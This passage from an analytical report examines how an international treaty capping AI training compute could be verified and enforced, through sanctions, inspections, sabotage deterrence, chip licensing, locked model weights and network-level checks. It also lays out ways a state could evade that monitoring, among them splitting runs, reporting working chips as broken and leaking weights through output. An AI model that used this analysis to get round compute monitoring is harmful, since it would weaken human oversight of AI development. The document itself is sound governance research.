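| Air strikes on data centers | 19B | 95% |

With these illustrative ratios, a single alarm from the monitoring system considered earlier, which made a violation 46% likely, justifies a suspension and nothing stronger. Confirmation by a second, independent system, which raised the probability to 93%, is enough for sanctions or sabotage but not for air strikes. However, a government that expects to lose everything if its rival finishes the run will set B very high and may then consider weak evidence sufficient even for an attack, which is the main danger in letting it decide alone.

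The response also affects how much access a state can safely give. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the transparency-security tradeoff often leaves no level of access that both sides can accept, so states keep arming even though both would save money by stopping. Daley takes this as the first of three warnings for AI agreements. The Verifier requires more access when the response needs strong evidence, but the Prover will tolerate less when the response involves force, because information that helps an inspector find a data center also helps an attacker bomb it.

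### When each state judges for itself

The least demanding arrangement lets each party decide for itself whether the other has cheated and, if so, stop complying with the limit. Secret intelligence can be enough for this, because a government has to convince only its own leaders. The United States did this under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of land-based missiles. In 2014 it publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, but it gave few details, partly to protect its sources, and did not name the missile until 2017. NATO endorsed the charge in December 2018, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019. It could have left years earlier on its own intelligence, but convincing its allies took much longer.

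The Prover has to grant relatively little access, since the Verifier can fill some gaps with satellites and spies and doesn't have to show anyone what they find. Admitting inspectors carries the usual risk of leaks, but the worst their findings can do is lead the other side to end its own restraint. But a compliant state has no protection against bad faith, because a rival that wants to leave anyway can cite secret evidence that nobody can test.

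Withdrawal is also slow if the treaty requires long notice. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a notice period of 12 months, and the Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days. Such periods discourage rash exits, but in the example agreement a state that responded by withdrawing would have to keep the limit long after its rival had finished a 2.9-day run. A treaty that relies on this response should therefore include a right to suspend the limits immediately, separate from the right to leave. Even then, the violator loses only the other side's restraint, which is too weak a penalty for a state that values winning the race highly.

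### Evidence that other governments will accept

Sanctions by a group of states can add to that penalty, but each member has to believe the accusation. Suppose sanctions work only if five governments take part, and each has an 80% chance of finding the evidence convincing. If they decide independently, all five will be convinced only 33% of the time. The penalty would then have to be more than twice the gain from the violation to deter it, even if detection were perfect. Real governments see much the same evidence and watch what their allies do, so the chance that all five agree would probably be higher. But they also have reasons to disbelieve an accusation, such as trade with the accused.

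Some violations are easy to show. In October 1962 the United States displayed aerial photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba to the UN Security Council, and delegates could roughly tell what they showed. A photograph of a data center can't expose a forbidden training run. An accuser under the example agreement would have to present logs, power measurements or the results of recomputed work, and other governments would have to trust the equipment that produced them.

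Methods that protect the Prover's secrets make it harder to convince other governments of a violation. Harack and colleagues describe an arrangement in which human assessors examine sensitive data inside a guarded facility and may send out only one bit per judgment, compliant or not. That verdict could satisfy a Verifier that helped build the facility, but a third government would have little other evidence and would have to trust the facility's integrity. If the parties want that government's help with sanctions, they should let it inspect the equipment before any dispute arises.

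A refusal to admit inspectors is easier to prove than a hidden violation, which makes it especially useful as evidence for collective action. But it does not prove that the state committed such a violation, so a group of states that wants to punish refusal itself should say so in the treaty.

A few governments could impose a severe sanction by cutting off a violator's supply of new chips. Scher and colleagues point out that ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and that two or three companies dominate the production of high-bandwidth memory, another essential component. The violator's existing chips would keep running, so the sanction would reduce what it could compute in later years without stopping the run in progress. It would also threaten China much more than the United States, whose allies host most of these companies,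 and an agreement between equal parties needs a penalty that both fear.

Collective sanctions make inspection more contentious. Anything inspectors take out of a building may appear in a public case against the Prover, so the Prover has reason to dispute their procedures and limit what they may record. But the Verifier needs more records than it would for its own decision, because it must be able to show them to others.

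### International inspectors and national regulators

A finding by an international body carries more weight than an accusation by a rival. The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors report to a board of 35 states, which can find that a country has broken its obligations and refer the matter to the Security Council. In Iran's case, more than four years passed between the first public disclosure and the first sanctions. An exile group disclosed the enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, the board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, and the Council imposed sanctions in December 2006. Under the example agreement, a state using 1% of its chip stock could complete five forbidden runs in a row in that time.

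The Chemical Weapons Convention has one of the strongest inspection clauses in arms control. Any party that suspects a violation can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another party's territory. The convention's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. No party made such a demand in the convention's first 25 years. A state that demands an inspection and finds nothing loses credibility, and it may face a demand in return.

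International findings can lag far behind national decisions, as they did over Syria's use of chemical weapons. After an attack on the town of Douma in April 2018, the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian facilities within a week, relying on their own evidence. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, reported in March 2019 that someone had probably used chlorine there, and named the Syrian air force as responsible in January 2023. Russia had vetoed the renewal of an earlier joint investigation by the organisation and the UN. In 2021 the convention's members suspended Syria's vote over other attacks, a decision that no single state could veto.

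Under the Biological Weapons Convention, a party can complain to the Security Council, but the convention has no standing inspectors to establish the facts. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak near a secret Soviet weapons facility in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. The United States suspected a violation, Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. Russia's president admitted the military cause in 1992. The complaint procedure is equally poor at clearing an innocent state. Russia used it against the United States in 2022 over laboratories in Ukraine. Only China voted with Russia for an investigation, and the rejection did not settle the dispute between Russia and the United States.

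Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, no permanent member of the UN Security Council could veto the return of sanctions. Any of the major participants could notify the Council of serious non-compliance, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that vote, which would bring the sanctions back. An agreement on chips could use the same mechanism, though 30 days is long enough for a forbidden run on 10% of one state's chips. The mechanism also gives the accuser a lot of power, since nobody has to confirm the accusation first.

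Harack and colleagues call verification direct when a state or an international institution examines the Prover's activities itself, and indirect when it relies on an intermediary, usually a national regulator. An international organization could certify that each country has put the agreed rules into its domestic law and enforces them, much as already happens in civil aviation. Or states could send groups of experts to assess one another's systems, as members of the Financial Action Task Force do for rules against money laundering. Harack and colleagues expect Verifiers to prefer direct verification because it gives them more reliable information, and Provers to prefer indirect verification because it keeps foreigners away from their most valuable secrets.

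Indirect verification suits aviation because governments don't want their own airliners to crash, so a regulator that uncovers a careless airline is helping its government. In the example agreement, the government may order the forbidden run, and its regulator would be under pressure to certify that no run took place. The regulator's certificate can still be good evidence that no private company is hiding a run from its government, but other states will give it little weight when they suspect the government itself.

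The Verifier can combine reports from a national regulator with direct checks. Suppose a state has a million chips in 100 data centers of 10,000 chips each, and the regulator files a daily report for every site. A forbidden run takes about 290 site-days of computing, however the state divides it among its sites. If each report has a 1% chance of being checked directly, and a check always exposes a false report, the Verifier has about a 95% chance of catching the run. This would take roughly one check a day across the whole country. The Verifier could still miss a state that diverts less than 1% of the work at every site for a year, because every report would be almost correct and an inspector might attribute the difference to ordinary error.

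### The procedure in the draft treaty

Scher and colleagues drafted their agreement to halt progress toward AI far more capable than humans, a stricter purpose than the example agreement's. Their draft bans training above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the limit in the example. A million chips could exceed the draft's limit in 42 minutes, so it relies on continuous monitoring of declared chips, which the parties would gather in monitored sites. If the monitoring can't provide enough assurance, the chips have to be switched off until it can, even if nobody has proved a violation.

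The draft allows challenge inspections of suspected sites. A party submits credible information to an Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China. If the Council approves, the host country must grant access within 24 hours. While inspectors wait, officials from another party may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the requesting and the inspected state approve the members of the team, and the inspectors may report only information relevant to the treaty. Each country can receive at most 20 such inspections a year. The 24-hour rule is fast enough for small hidden sites, because 1,000 chips would need about 29 days to reach the draft's limit.

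The Council decides by consensus, so if the United States asks to inspect a site in China, China can block the inspection with its own vote. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an accused country can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of the Council votes against it. The consensus rule would work well against third countries, and the two powers may accept nothing stricter for themselves, but it lets either of them block challenge inspections of its own sites, where they matter most.

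A state that receives a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. The complaining state can then ask the Council for help, including a challenge inspection. Allowing 24 hours for access, this takes at least six days even if the Council votes at once. In the example agreement, that would be too late for a run that uses the full stock. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, require the state to give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. These include cyberattacks on AI projects, the seizure of chips, and military strikes on data centers.

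Any party may take Protective Actions without the Council's recommendation if it has credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or is about to. The actions must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council must come first. The acting state must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. Other parties promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these requirements.

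Under a definition in the draft treaty, the parties presume that AI development aims at superintelligence if it exceeds the treaty's limits without authorization. The accuser has to show what the chips did but doesn't have to prove what the developers intended, so the required evidence is easier to obtain. To help bring out more evidence, the draft also offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families and treats retaliation against them as a violation.

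The Council reviews every Protective Action afterward, but this also requires consensus, so a Council member that attacked without good reason could block a finding against itself. In a dispute between the two leading powers, each would in practice judge for itself, though the treaty would set deadlines and require them to give reasons. Scher and colleagues seem to accept this, since they expect the United States and China to insist on their own verification and acknowledge that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

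The draft has the United States and China each verify compliance independently, and it requires the treaty's technical body to pass them everything it learns, unfiltered. This gives each of them the best possible basis for judging violations, but it also gives them detailed information about each other's data centers, and the treaty permits strikes on data centers. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, a state in this position would start to restrict its inspectors.

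### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that states would resort to sabotage whatever a treaty said. AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* summarizes their argument. A state that builds superintelligence either keeps control of it and can then undermine its rivals' security, or loses control and endangers everyone. Both outcomes harm its rivals, so they would threaten to sabotage the project or carry out the sabotage. If the threat is credible, no state has much to gain from trying to build superintelligence. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. The means range from espionage and covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centers.

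For this to deter anyone, the rival must know where the project's chips are. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centers with around 10,000 H100-equivalents, which would cover large projects. The rival must also know what the chips are doing and how close the project is to success, which satellites can't reveal. After an attack, it must be able to tell whether the attack worked.

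Objections to the idea focus on these requirements. Longterm Wiki's *MAIM (Mutually Assured AI Malfunction)* lists critics at MIRI, the RAND Corporation and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, whose concerns include observability, unclear red lines, escalation and differences from nuclear deterrence. Those differences seem to me to be the root of the other concerns. A nuclear power responds to an unmistakable attack that has already happened. Under MAIM, a state has to act on a forecast about someone else's research project before that project succeeds. It may act too late if it waits for certainty, or attack a project that was never going to succeed if it doesn't.

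Under the example agreement, an attacker would have to destroy or disable 97% of the declared chips, leaving no more than about 32,000 working, to stretch a forbidden training run from 2.9 days to at least 90. Destroying half would only double the time. Bombing would also leave intact any copies of a partly trained model that the state keeps elsewhere. Covert sabotage, such as corrupting the training so that the model comes out useless, could take fewer resources, but it requires access to the project's software, which the target would be trying hard to prevent.

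Harack and colleagues observe that the victim of a cyberattack often can't tell who was responsible, so the threat of punishment is weak and such attacks are common. A state that can sabotage its rival without being punished will be less careful about the evidence of a violation, and will end up damaging compliant projects too.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics of MAIM that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. In their view, the threat of sabotage already exists, so it is more useful to ask which measures would make it more stable. This reply is a good answer to the charge that MAIM creates a new danger. It is weaker on whether states can observe each other's AI work well enough, because a state that would attack in any case may also do so on poor information. Defenders of MAIM also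 think states could build cooperation and verification on it.

An agreement could set a limit of 10^26 FLOP, which is a much clearer red line than "a bid for dominance", and inspectors could report whether a state is approaching it. Fear of sabotage might make a compliant state keen to prove its innocence, but the state would also want to hide its chips from attack, and inspectors would learn where they are. Harack and colleagues sketch a compromise in which states train models only in large data centers at known locations and keep the chips that run military systems in sealed containers at secret locations. A state that broke the agreement would then put its AI development at risk but not its armed forces, which reduces the temptation to strike first.

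### Iraq and Iran

Iraq is one of Coe and Vaynman's main cases. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council kept sanctions on Iraq until UN inspectors could confirm that it had given up its banned weapons. Iraq secretly destroyed much of its stock that summer and kept poor records, so it couldn't later prove what it had done. It obstructed the inspectors partly because it feared they would expose its security services, and that fear was reasonable. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on those services. When the United States and Britain bombed Iraq in December 1998, they hit security headquarters as well as suspected weapons sites. UN weapons inspectors left just before the bombing and did not return for almost four years.

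In February 2003 the United States presented intelligence to the Security Council that Iraq was still hiding weapons of mass destruction. It failed to persuade most of the Council, invaded anyway, and found no stockpiles. A rule that treated obstruction as proof of hidden weapons would have led to the same wrong conclusion. An agreement is safer if it makes obstruction a violation in its own right, with a fixed and moderate penalty, and requires further evidence before anyone uses force.

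Iran began restricting monitoring in 2021, after the United States had left the nuclear agreement, but inspectors still had regular access to its declared enrichment plants in early June 2025. On June 12 the Agency's board again found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States joined nine days later. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, and that Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed facilities since. Britain, France and Germany then triggered the return of UN sanctions, which took effect at the end of September 2025. Russia and China refused to recognize them.

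More than a year later, neither the strikes nor the sanctions had restored access. In the quarter before its November 2026 board meeting, the Agency inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in Iran, Murphy reports, and Iran's highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade, remained unaccounted for. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes the Agency as also "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared in 2025 but not opened to inspectors. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that further attacks hit nuclear facilities in the war that began on February 28, 2026.

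Iran blames the attacks for the halt in inspections. *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026), from the state broadcaster PressTV, reports that the government called normal inspections "materially impracticable" under continuing aggression. Iran has also objected to an American reward for information about its nuclear program, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). The draft treaty's offers of asylum to whistleblowers could provoke similar complaints. The United States and its European allies answer that no technical obstacle prevents inspections, and the Agency's director, Rafael Grossi, says Iran is legally obliged to allow access. Iran may well have something to hide, but it closed the bombed sites three months before the sanctions returned, which suggests that the strikes did more than the sanctions to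 end inspections there.

The strikes thus removed much of the capacity that inspectors knew about, but they also left inspectors without knowledge of what remained. That would be a bad trade in an agreement on chips. If an attack destroyed 95% of the stock in the example agreement and the target then expelled the inspectors, it would still have 50,000 unmonitored chips, enough to complete a forbidden run in 58 days.

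### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Uranium enrichment leaves particles that nuclear inspectors can pick up with a cotton swab months later, and such samples helped expose Iran's undeclared work in 2003. A finished AI training run leaves a model and some logs, but the state can move the model and delete the logs. Unless monitors recorded the run or fixed the logs' contents at the time, a later inspection may find only chips doing ordinary work. Monitors therefore have to collect the evidence needed for an outside response continuously, before anyone has a specific suspicion.

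The balance of power is different too. Iraq, Syria and Iran were much weaker than the states that attacked them, and none had nuclear weapons. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then tested a bomb in 2006, and the sanctions that followed did not stop its program. The parties to an agreement on AI chips would include at least two nuclear powers with large economies, and a strike by one on the other's data centers could start a war far worse than the violation. Daley adds that some nuclear agreements rested on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability, but a race that might end in a lasting monopoly gives rivals no comparable reason for restraint. Threats of force between such rivals are hard to believe except in the most extreme cases, and milder responses take longer than a fast training run.

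## Permission to run a computation and permission to use its results

Governments that need weeks to agree on sanctions could still stop a three-day training run if the chips stopped by default. Under hardware licensing, a chip runs only until its current license expires, so whoever issues the licenses can end a violation by not renewing them. In a related arrangement, the chips run freely but encrypt the finished model, and the Prover can't use it until a check is over. Both arrangements put the response in place before anyone suspects a violation.

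### How a chip gets its license

Licensing has a precedent in some Intel processors, as Harack and colleagues note. Research groups led by Onni Aarne and Gabriel Kulp proposed licensing AI chips so that a stolen or smuggled chip would soon stop working. Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) turned their proposal into a detailed design that a manufacturer could deliver by updating a chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it.

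A license in this design is a small file with the ID of one chip, a serial number, and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip's work. The regulator signs the file with a private key that only it has. The chip checks the signature with the matching public key, which cannot be used to forge one. When the chip starts up, it looks for a license with its own ID, a valid signature, and a higher serial number than any it has used. It records that number and adds the allowance to a meter, which counts down while the chip is in use. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another license.

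*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara et al., 2025) describes licenses for a set amount of work, such as a number of operations, after which the chip either shuts down or continues at reduced capacity. Reduced capacity is less disruptive for a hospital or a bank whose license lapses by accident, but the remaining capacity has to be very low. If the million chips in the example agreement dropped to 10% of capacity without a license, together they could still finish a forbidden run in 29 days. To keep the breakout time at 90 days, they would have to drop to about 3%.

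Offline licensing, the kind that Petrie designed, doesn't need a reliable connection between the chip and the issuer. The operator of an isolated data center can carry the requests out on a storage device and bring the licenses back, which suits military sites. However, the Prover can save up offline licenses and keep computing after the issuer stops granting them. Petrie suggests that the regulator grant new licenses only after it receives signed reports from the chips showing that they have used their old ones. Online licensing needs a connection but lets chips renew their licenses much more often.

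Harack and colleagues describe a renewal process that prevents hoarding more directly. When a chip requests a license, the issuer replies with a challenge, a string of characters that the Prover could not have predicted. The chip encrypts the string with a private key stored inside it and returns the result. This convinces the issuer that the answer came from that chip, so the issuer signs a temporary license. The exchange repeats when the license is about to expire. The Prover cannot prepare answers for later renewals, because the issuer has not yet written the challenges.

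Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes new chips that would be much harder to unlock. Thousands of small circuits called security blocks are spread throughout the chip, and each controls a simple but essential function, such as adding numbers or routing data. Each block has a usage allowance, which is zero whenever the chip powers on. The block generates a nonce, a random number for one-time use, and the operator forwards it to the issuer, who returns a license valid only for that nonce. The license raises the allowance, and every operation lowers it. When it reaches zero, the block stops performing its function, which makes the whole computation faulty. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of a chip like the H100.

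The design requires a regular "on" signal because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded, disconnected, or in an unknown place.

Petrie's main design stores only the issuer's public key on the chip, so an attacker has no secret to extract, unlike in Harack and colleagues' exchange. But a random nonce doesn't identify the chip that produced it. The issuer knows how much computing it has licensed but not whether a declared chip will do the work, and an undeclared chip could take the place of a broken one on the register. The total amount of licensed computing would still be right, which is what matters most for a limit on compute.

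The owner of an isolated data center might also fear that its chips were sending out encrypted secrets as nonces, since both look random. Petrie estimates that each chip sends out about 10 kilobytes of nonces per renewal, or 10 gigabytes for a million chips.

None of this hardware is ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) reviewed 20 mechanisms and rated on-chip metering of computation as technically plausible but without a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and that it would take four more years to become widespread. The H100 already counts its operations, but its counters exist for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined cheat. Petrie's firmware design could be ready sooner. The 2024 estimate was that a fairly robust version would take six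 months to develop, and that it would take a year before existing chips with common security features could support it. The H100 appears to have those features. A state with physical access to its chips might still break the firmware lock, though perhaps not easily on thousands of them.

### What the Verifier has to know

The Verifier must be sure that every chip stops without a license and, according to Harack and colleagues, must also see every license that anyone issues. If both conditions hold, an unlicensed chip needs no further monitoring. For example, if the parties agreed to switch off half their chips, the Verifier would need no logs or power readings from that half.

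Inspectors could test the first condition by choosing chips at random, withholding their licenses and watching whether they stop. If a fraction p of the chips has a broken lock, a test of n chips finds at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose that 1% of the declared chips, or 10,000, can run without a license. Testing 300 chips then has a 95% chance of exposing the problem. Petrie's security goal for the off-switch is to prevent the unauthorized use of 10,000 or more chips. In the example agreement, 10,000 chips need 290 days for a forbidden run, so testing 300 chips every month would almost certainly reveal the broken locks before the run finished. The inspectors must pick the chips themselves, and the Prover must not be able to repair a lock before they arrive.

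The second condition concerns the issuer's records. In Petrie's firmware design, every license has a serial number, and chips may be able to send signed reports of the licenses they have used. A Verifier could compare these reports with the list of licenses it has seen. If the list for one chip ends at number 55 and the chip reports number 57, someone has issued licenses in secret. The risk of secret licenses depends heavily on who holds the signing keys, which is a separate decision.

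A license allows a computation to run but doesn't show what ran. Since one forbidden run uses less than 1% of a year's computation, even a complete list of licenses is very little evidence that the Prover stayed within the limit. But licensing lets the Verifier ask about recent work before it grants the next renewal, which the Prover needs. If the answers are poor, the Prover can have gained at most what its last licenses allowed.

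### How long a license should last

A 30-day license for all one million chips allows

10^6 × 4 × 10^14 × 30 × 86,400 ≈ 10^27 FLOP,

which is ten times the limit.

| License lifetime, whole stock | Computation allowed | Forbidden runs it could cover |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10^27 FLOP | 10 |
| 7 days | 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP | 2.4 |
| 2.9 days | 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 1 |
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 0.35 |

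The sample license in Petrie's 2024 report allows 10^15 clock cycles. That lasts an H100 about six days, so a million of these licenses would cover two forbidden runs. If licenses don't specify what work the chips may do, licenses for the whole stock of chips have to expire within 2.9 days to prevent a forbidden run. Even that is too long if the Prover starts from a lawful model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, because the rest of the run takes only seven hours. If each chip also has a spare license, the lifetime has to be halved.

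Existing chips may be unable to handle such short licenses. To stop an operator from using a license twice, the firmware design can record each license in memory that the chip can write to but never erase. Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused bits of this memory. With 100 bits and a service life of five years, each license would have to last about 18 days, which is six times as long as the example agreement allows. If the chip instead sends a fresh random number with each request, as in the off-switch design, it doesn't need to record old licenses.

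A short license lifetime does not stop a training run if the issuer grants every renewal. The issuer can refuse when a license expires, but it needs grounds for refusing, and licensing declared jobs is the obvious way to provide them. A Prover might apply to use 50,000 chips for 20 days, which allows at most 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. This license could safely last for the whole job if the job is what the Prover says it is. But three such jobs add up to slightly more than 10^26 FLOP, and a Prover could declare one forbidden run as three lawful ones, each continuing from the model the previous one produced. The Verifier therefore has to know which model each job starts from.

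The designs described so far control whether a chip runs, but not what it runs. Petrie mentions licenses for particular models or approved workloads as future work. Until such licenses exist, the Verifier has to compare samples of the actual work with the applications.

Licensing does shorten the response. The condition for stopping a violation in time becomes

detection delay + remaining life of the license < duration of the violation.

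With daily reports and one-day licenses, the left-hand side is at most two days, so governments have about 0.9 days to decide even when the run uses the full stock. They don't have to decide if the agreement makes refusal automatic whenever a report is missing or unexplained.

A short refusal also does limited harm if the suspicion turns out to be wrong. If the whole stock is switched off for a day, the Prover loses 24 million chip-hours. That is a large loss, but a shutdown is much less dangerous than sabotage or an air strike, so weaker evidence can justify it. Harack and colleagues mention a more gradual version, which they call very hypothetical, in which the license sets the percentage of full performance a chip may reach. Two states could then lower each other's percentages slightly during a dispute and raise them again afterward. That would be useful in an agreement whose other punishments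 are mostly too slow or too severe.

### Late renewals and broken chips

If a chip's license expires and no request for a new one arrives, the chip may be idle, or someone may have broken the lock and no longer need licenses. Harack and colleagues suggest that a late request could immediately trigger a physical inspection or closer monitoring. If chips renew often, anyone tampering with one has little time before it misses a renewal request.

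AI chips often break down. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the training 220 times in 54 days. At the same rate, a stock of a million chips would have about 250 such faults a day. Many of these chips would work again after a restart or a repair, but on any given day an issuer would still receive no requests from many chips whose owners were complying with the agreement. Inspecting each one in person would overwhelm the inspectors.

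A Prover could exploit this by reporting 25 working chips a day as broken, on top of the 250 real faults, which would give it about 9,000 chips in a year. If it could also unlock them, they would complete a forbidden run in a little under 11 months. The 10% rise in reported failures might not alarm anyone, particularly after a change of cooling system or a new generation of chips.

Harack and colleagues conclude that losing connection to a chip is not reliable evidence of tampering and has to be supplemented with other information, such as data on networking and electric power. A truly dead chip draws no current and sends no traffic. The agreement could also require the Prover to keep all broken chips in a sealed store, where inspectors could count them and examine a sample. If a chip's request didn't arrive, inspectors would then routinely ask where the chip is, and would treat it as suspicious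 only if the Prover couldn't produce it.

### Results that stay locked until someone has checked them

The parties can control what comes out of the chips instead of when the chips run. Harack and colleagues call this enforced encryption of outbound data. The hardware encrypts a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, before they leave the chips. The Prover can train what it likes, but it cannot read the file it gets back.

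In a version with two keys, the process goes as follows.

1. The Prover and the Verifier each provide an encryption key, and both confirm that the hardware will use it.
2. After training, the hardware locks the weights with both keys, so neither side can open the file alone.
3. The Prover sends the locked file to a secure facility, such as a neutral data center. There, code that both sides have reviewed checks the model and reports only whether it complies.
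4. If it does, the Verifier hands over its key, and the Prover unlocks its own copy. The Verifier never sees the weights.

For the example agreement, the Prover would have to submit the training record as well as the weights, because the weights don't show how much computation went into them. The facility would check the record by re-running parts of the training.

This moves verification to the time between the end of the run and the first use of the model. The check can take a week, although the run took 2.9 days, because the Prover gains nothing from a model it can't open. Delay now mostly hurts the Prover, which has a reason to answer questions quickly because it wants to use the model. That helps the Verifier, but it also lets the Verifier hold up a rival's lawful models under the pretext of further checks. The agreement should therefore set a deadline for the verdict and specify what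 happens if the Verifier misses it.

If the Verifier withholds its key, the Prover loses the computing time it spent on the run. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, that is about 69 million H100-hours. At 2025 cloud rental prices of roughly $2 to $3 per H100-hour, the loss would be about $140 million to $210 million. That would matter to a company, but it is small to a government that expects a decisive advantage from the model.

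The lock deters violations mainly by denying the violator the model, so its deterrent effect depends on how good the check is. Suppose the facility recognizes 80% of forbidden models and the only penalty is losing the run. A determined state can keep trying until a model passes. It will need five attempts on average, which take about two weeks on its full stock of chips and cost $700 million to $1 billion. The agreement thus needs either a nearly perfect check or a further penalty the first time a model fails the check.

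The lock is also a poor defense against a state that leaves the agreement. Harack and colleagues note that if a dispute over a withheld key ended the agreement, the Prover would presumably never get the model back and have to create it again. They expect the large sums already spent on a model to encourage the Prover to cooperate. In the example agreement, though, a state that keeps its chips could repeat the run in another 2.9 days. A locked model is a stronger incentive to cooperate where states have few chips and training takes months.

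The hardware must also distinguish model weights, which it should lock, from other data leaving the data center, such as answers to users, which must remain readable. This is harder because a large model is spread over many chips, so Harack and colleagues expect the lock to work on pods, groups of chips in a common enclosure, rather than on single chips. Encrypting everything would remove the need to tell weights from other data, but it could be costly and would make the data center useless for serving customers. Even selective encryption slows transfers somewhat, and most AI hardware could not encrypt its fastest connections when Harack and colleagues wrote in 2025, though Nvidia's newer chips were about to make this possible.

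The lock can be no more secure than the technology it relies on. That could be confidential computing, which exists but might not withstand an attack by a state, or a separate secure processor beside the AI chip, which was still speculative in 2025. Information can also leak in ways the lock doesn't prevent. For example, someone who can ask a model enough questions can use the answers to build an approximate copy.

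An even simpler evasion is to leave the forbidden model inside the pod. The Prover then has no need to unlock the weights, and it can still use the model by sending in questions and reading the answers. To prevent this, the Verifier has to check that the answers leaving a data center come from an approved model.

### Checking the work from the network

Two designs from 2026 address this problem without trusting the AI chips' own reports. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, describes one of them. This design places the Prover's computers behind an interlock, a device that all their traffic has to pass through. The interlock records cryptographic fingerprints of the encrypted traffic, called commitments. From time to time, the Verifier picks an output at random, and the Prover has to show that a permitted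 computation on the recorded inputs would have predicted it well.

Better prediction leaves less room for hidden information in the output. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a site sends out a million tokens a second, and a permitted computation predicts them so well that only 0.01 bits per token remain unexplained. Smuggling out a 500-gigabyte model within that margin would take nearly 13 years. With one unexplained bit per token, it would take 46 days. The weights of frontier models amount to hundreds of gigabytes or more, according to *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, so the smaller margin protects them very well. It protects small secrets much less, because a one-megabyte file, large enough to describe a new training method, could get out in 13 minutes.

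The paper proposes three ways to repeat the computation confidentially. The Prover can do it inside an enclosure that the Verifier controls, the Verifier can do it inside one that the Prover controls, or the Prover can supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically, without revealing the private inputs, that a computation produced a result. The paper outlines a plan for a prototype but reports no tests.

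*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper by Naci Cankaya of MIRI, describes the other design. Its network taps record commitments to everything that enters or leaves the monitored site, while the Prover keeps the original data. When the Verifier later challenges a random part of the record, the Prover must enter the matching data into the checking environment, an isolated room in the Prover's data center where at least three small computer clusters repeat the work. The Prover trusts one cluster, the Verifier another, and a third party the last. A verdict leaves the room only if the clusters agree.

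Each side still needs fast AI chips to repeat the work, and it may not trust those either. Cankaya proposes giving these chips the inputs but not the output that the Prover claims. A simpler device, which that side does trust, then compares the chips' output with the claimed one. Since a compromised chip has no access to the claimed output, it can only pass by doing the computation correctly. The only components that both sides have to trust are simple optical ones, such as the glass splitters that copy a signal from one fiber to two, which inspectors can examine under a microscope.

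For a long time, repeating a computation seemed to give slightly different results, because AI chips round their numbers at every step and the order in which they add them affects the rounding. A cheat could blame a mismatch on this noise or hide information in it. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), Cankaya showed in experiments that the outputs of modern systems are reproducible to the last bit if the Verifier knows details of the setup such as the type of chip, the software versions, how the work was divided among chips, and how many requests the system processed together. Of the details the working paper lists, only the number of requests processed together changes during operation, and the Prover can log it as a single number. The computer that repeats the computation can use a different type of chip, because software can imitate the original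 chip's rounding.

A check of this kind now either passes or fails. That is an advance, though the working paper describes the demonstration as a proof of concept that Cankaya had not optimized for speed. The demonstration used a model with about four billion parameters and covered inference, the use of a finished model, rather than training.

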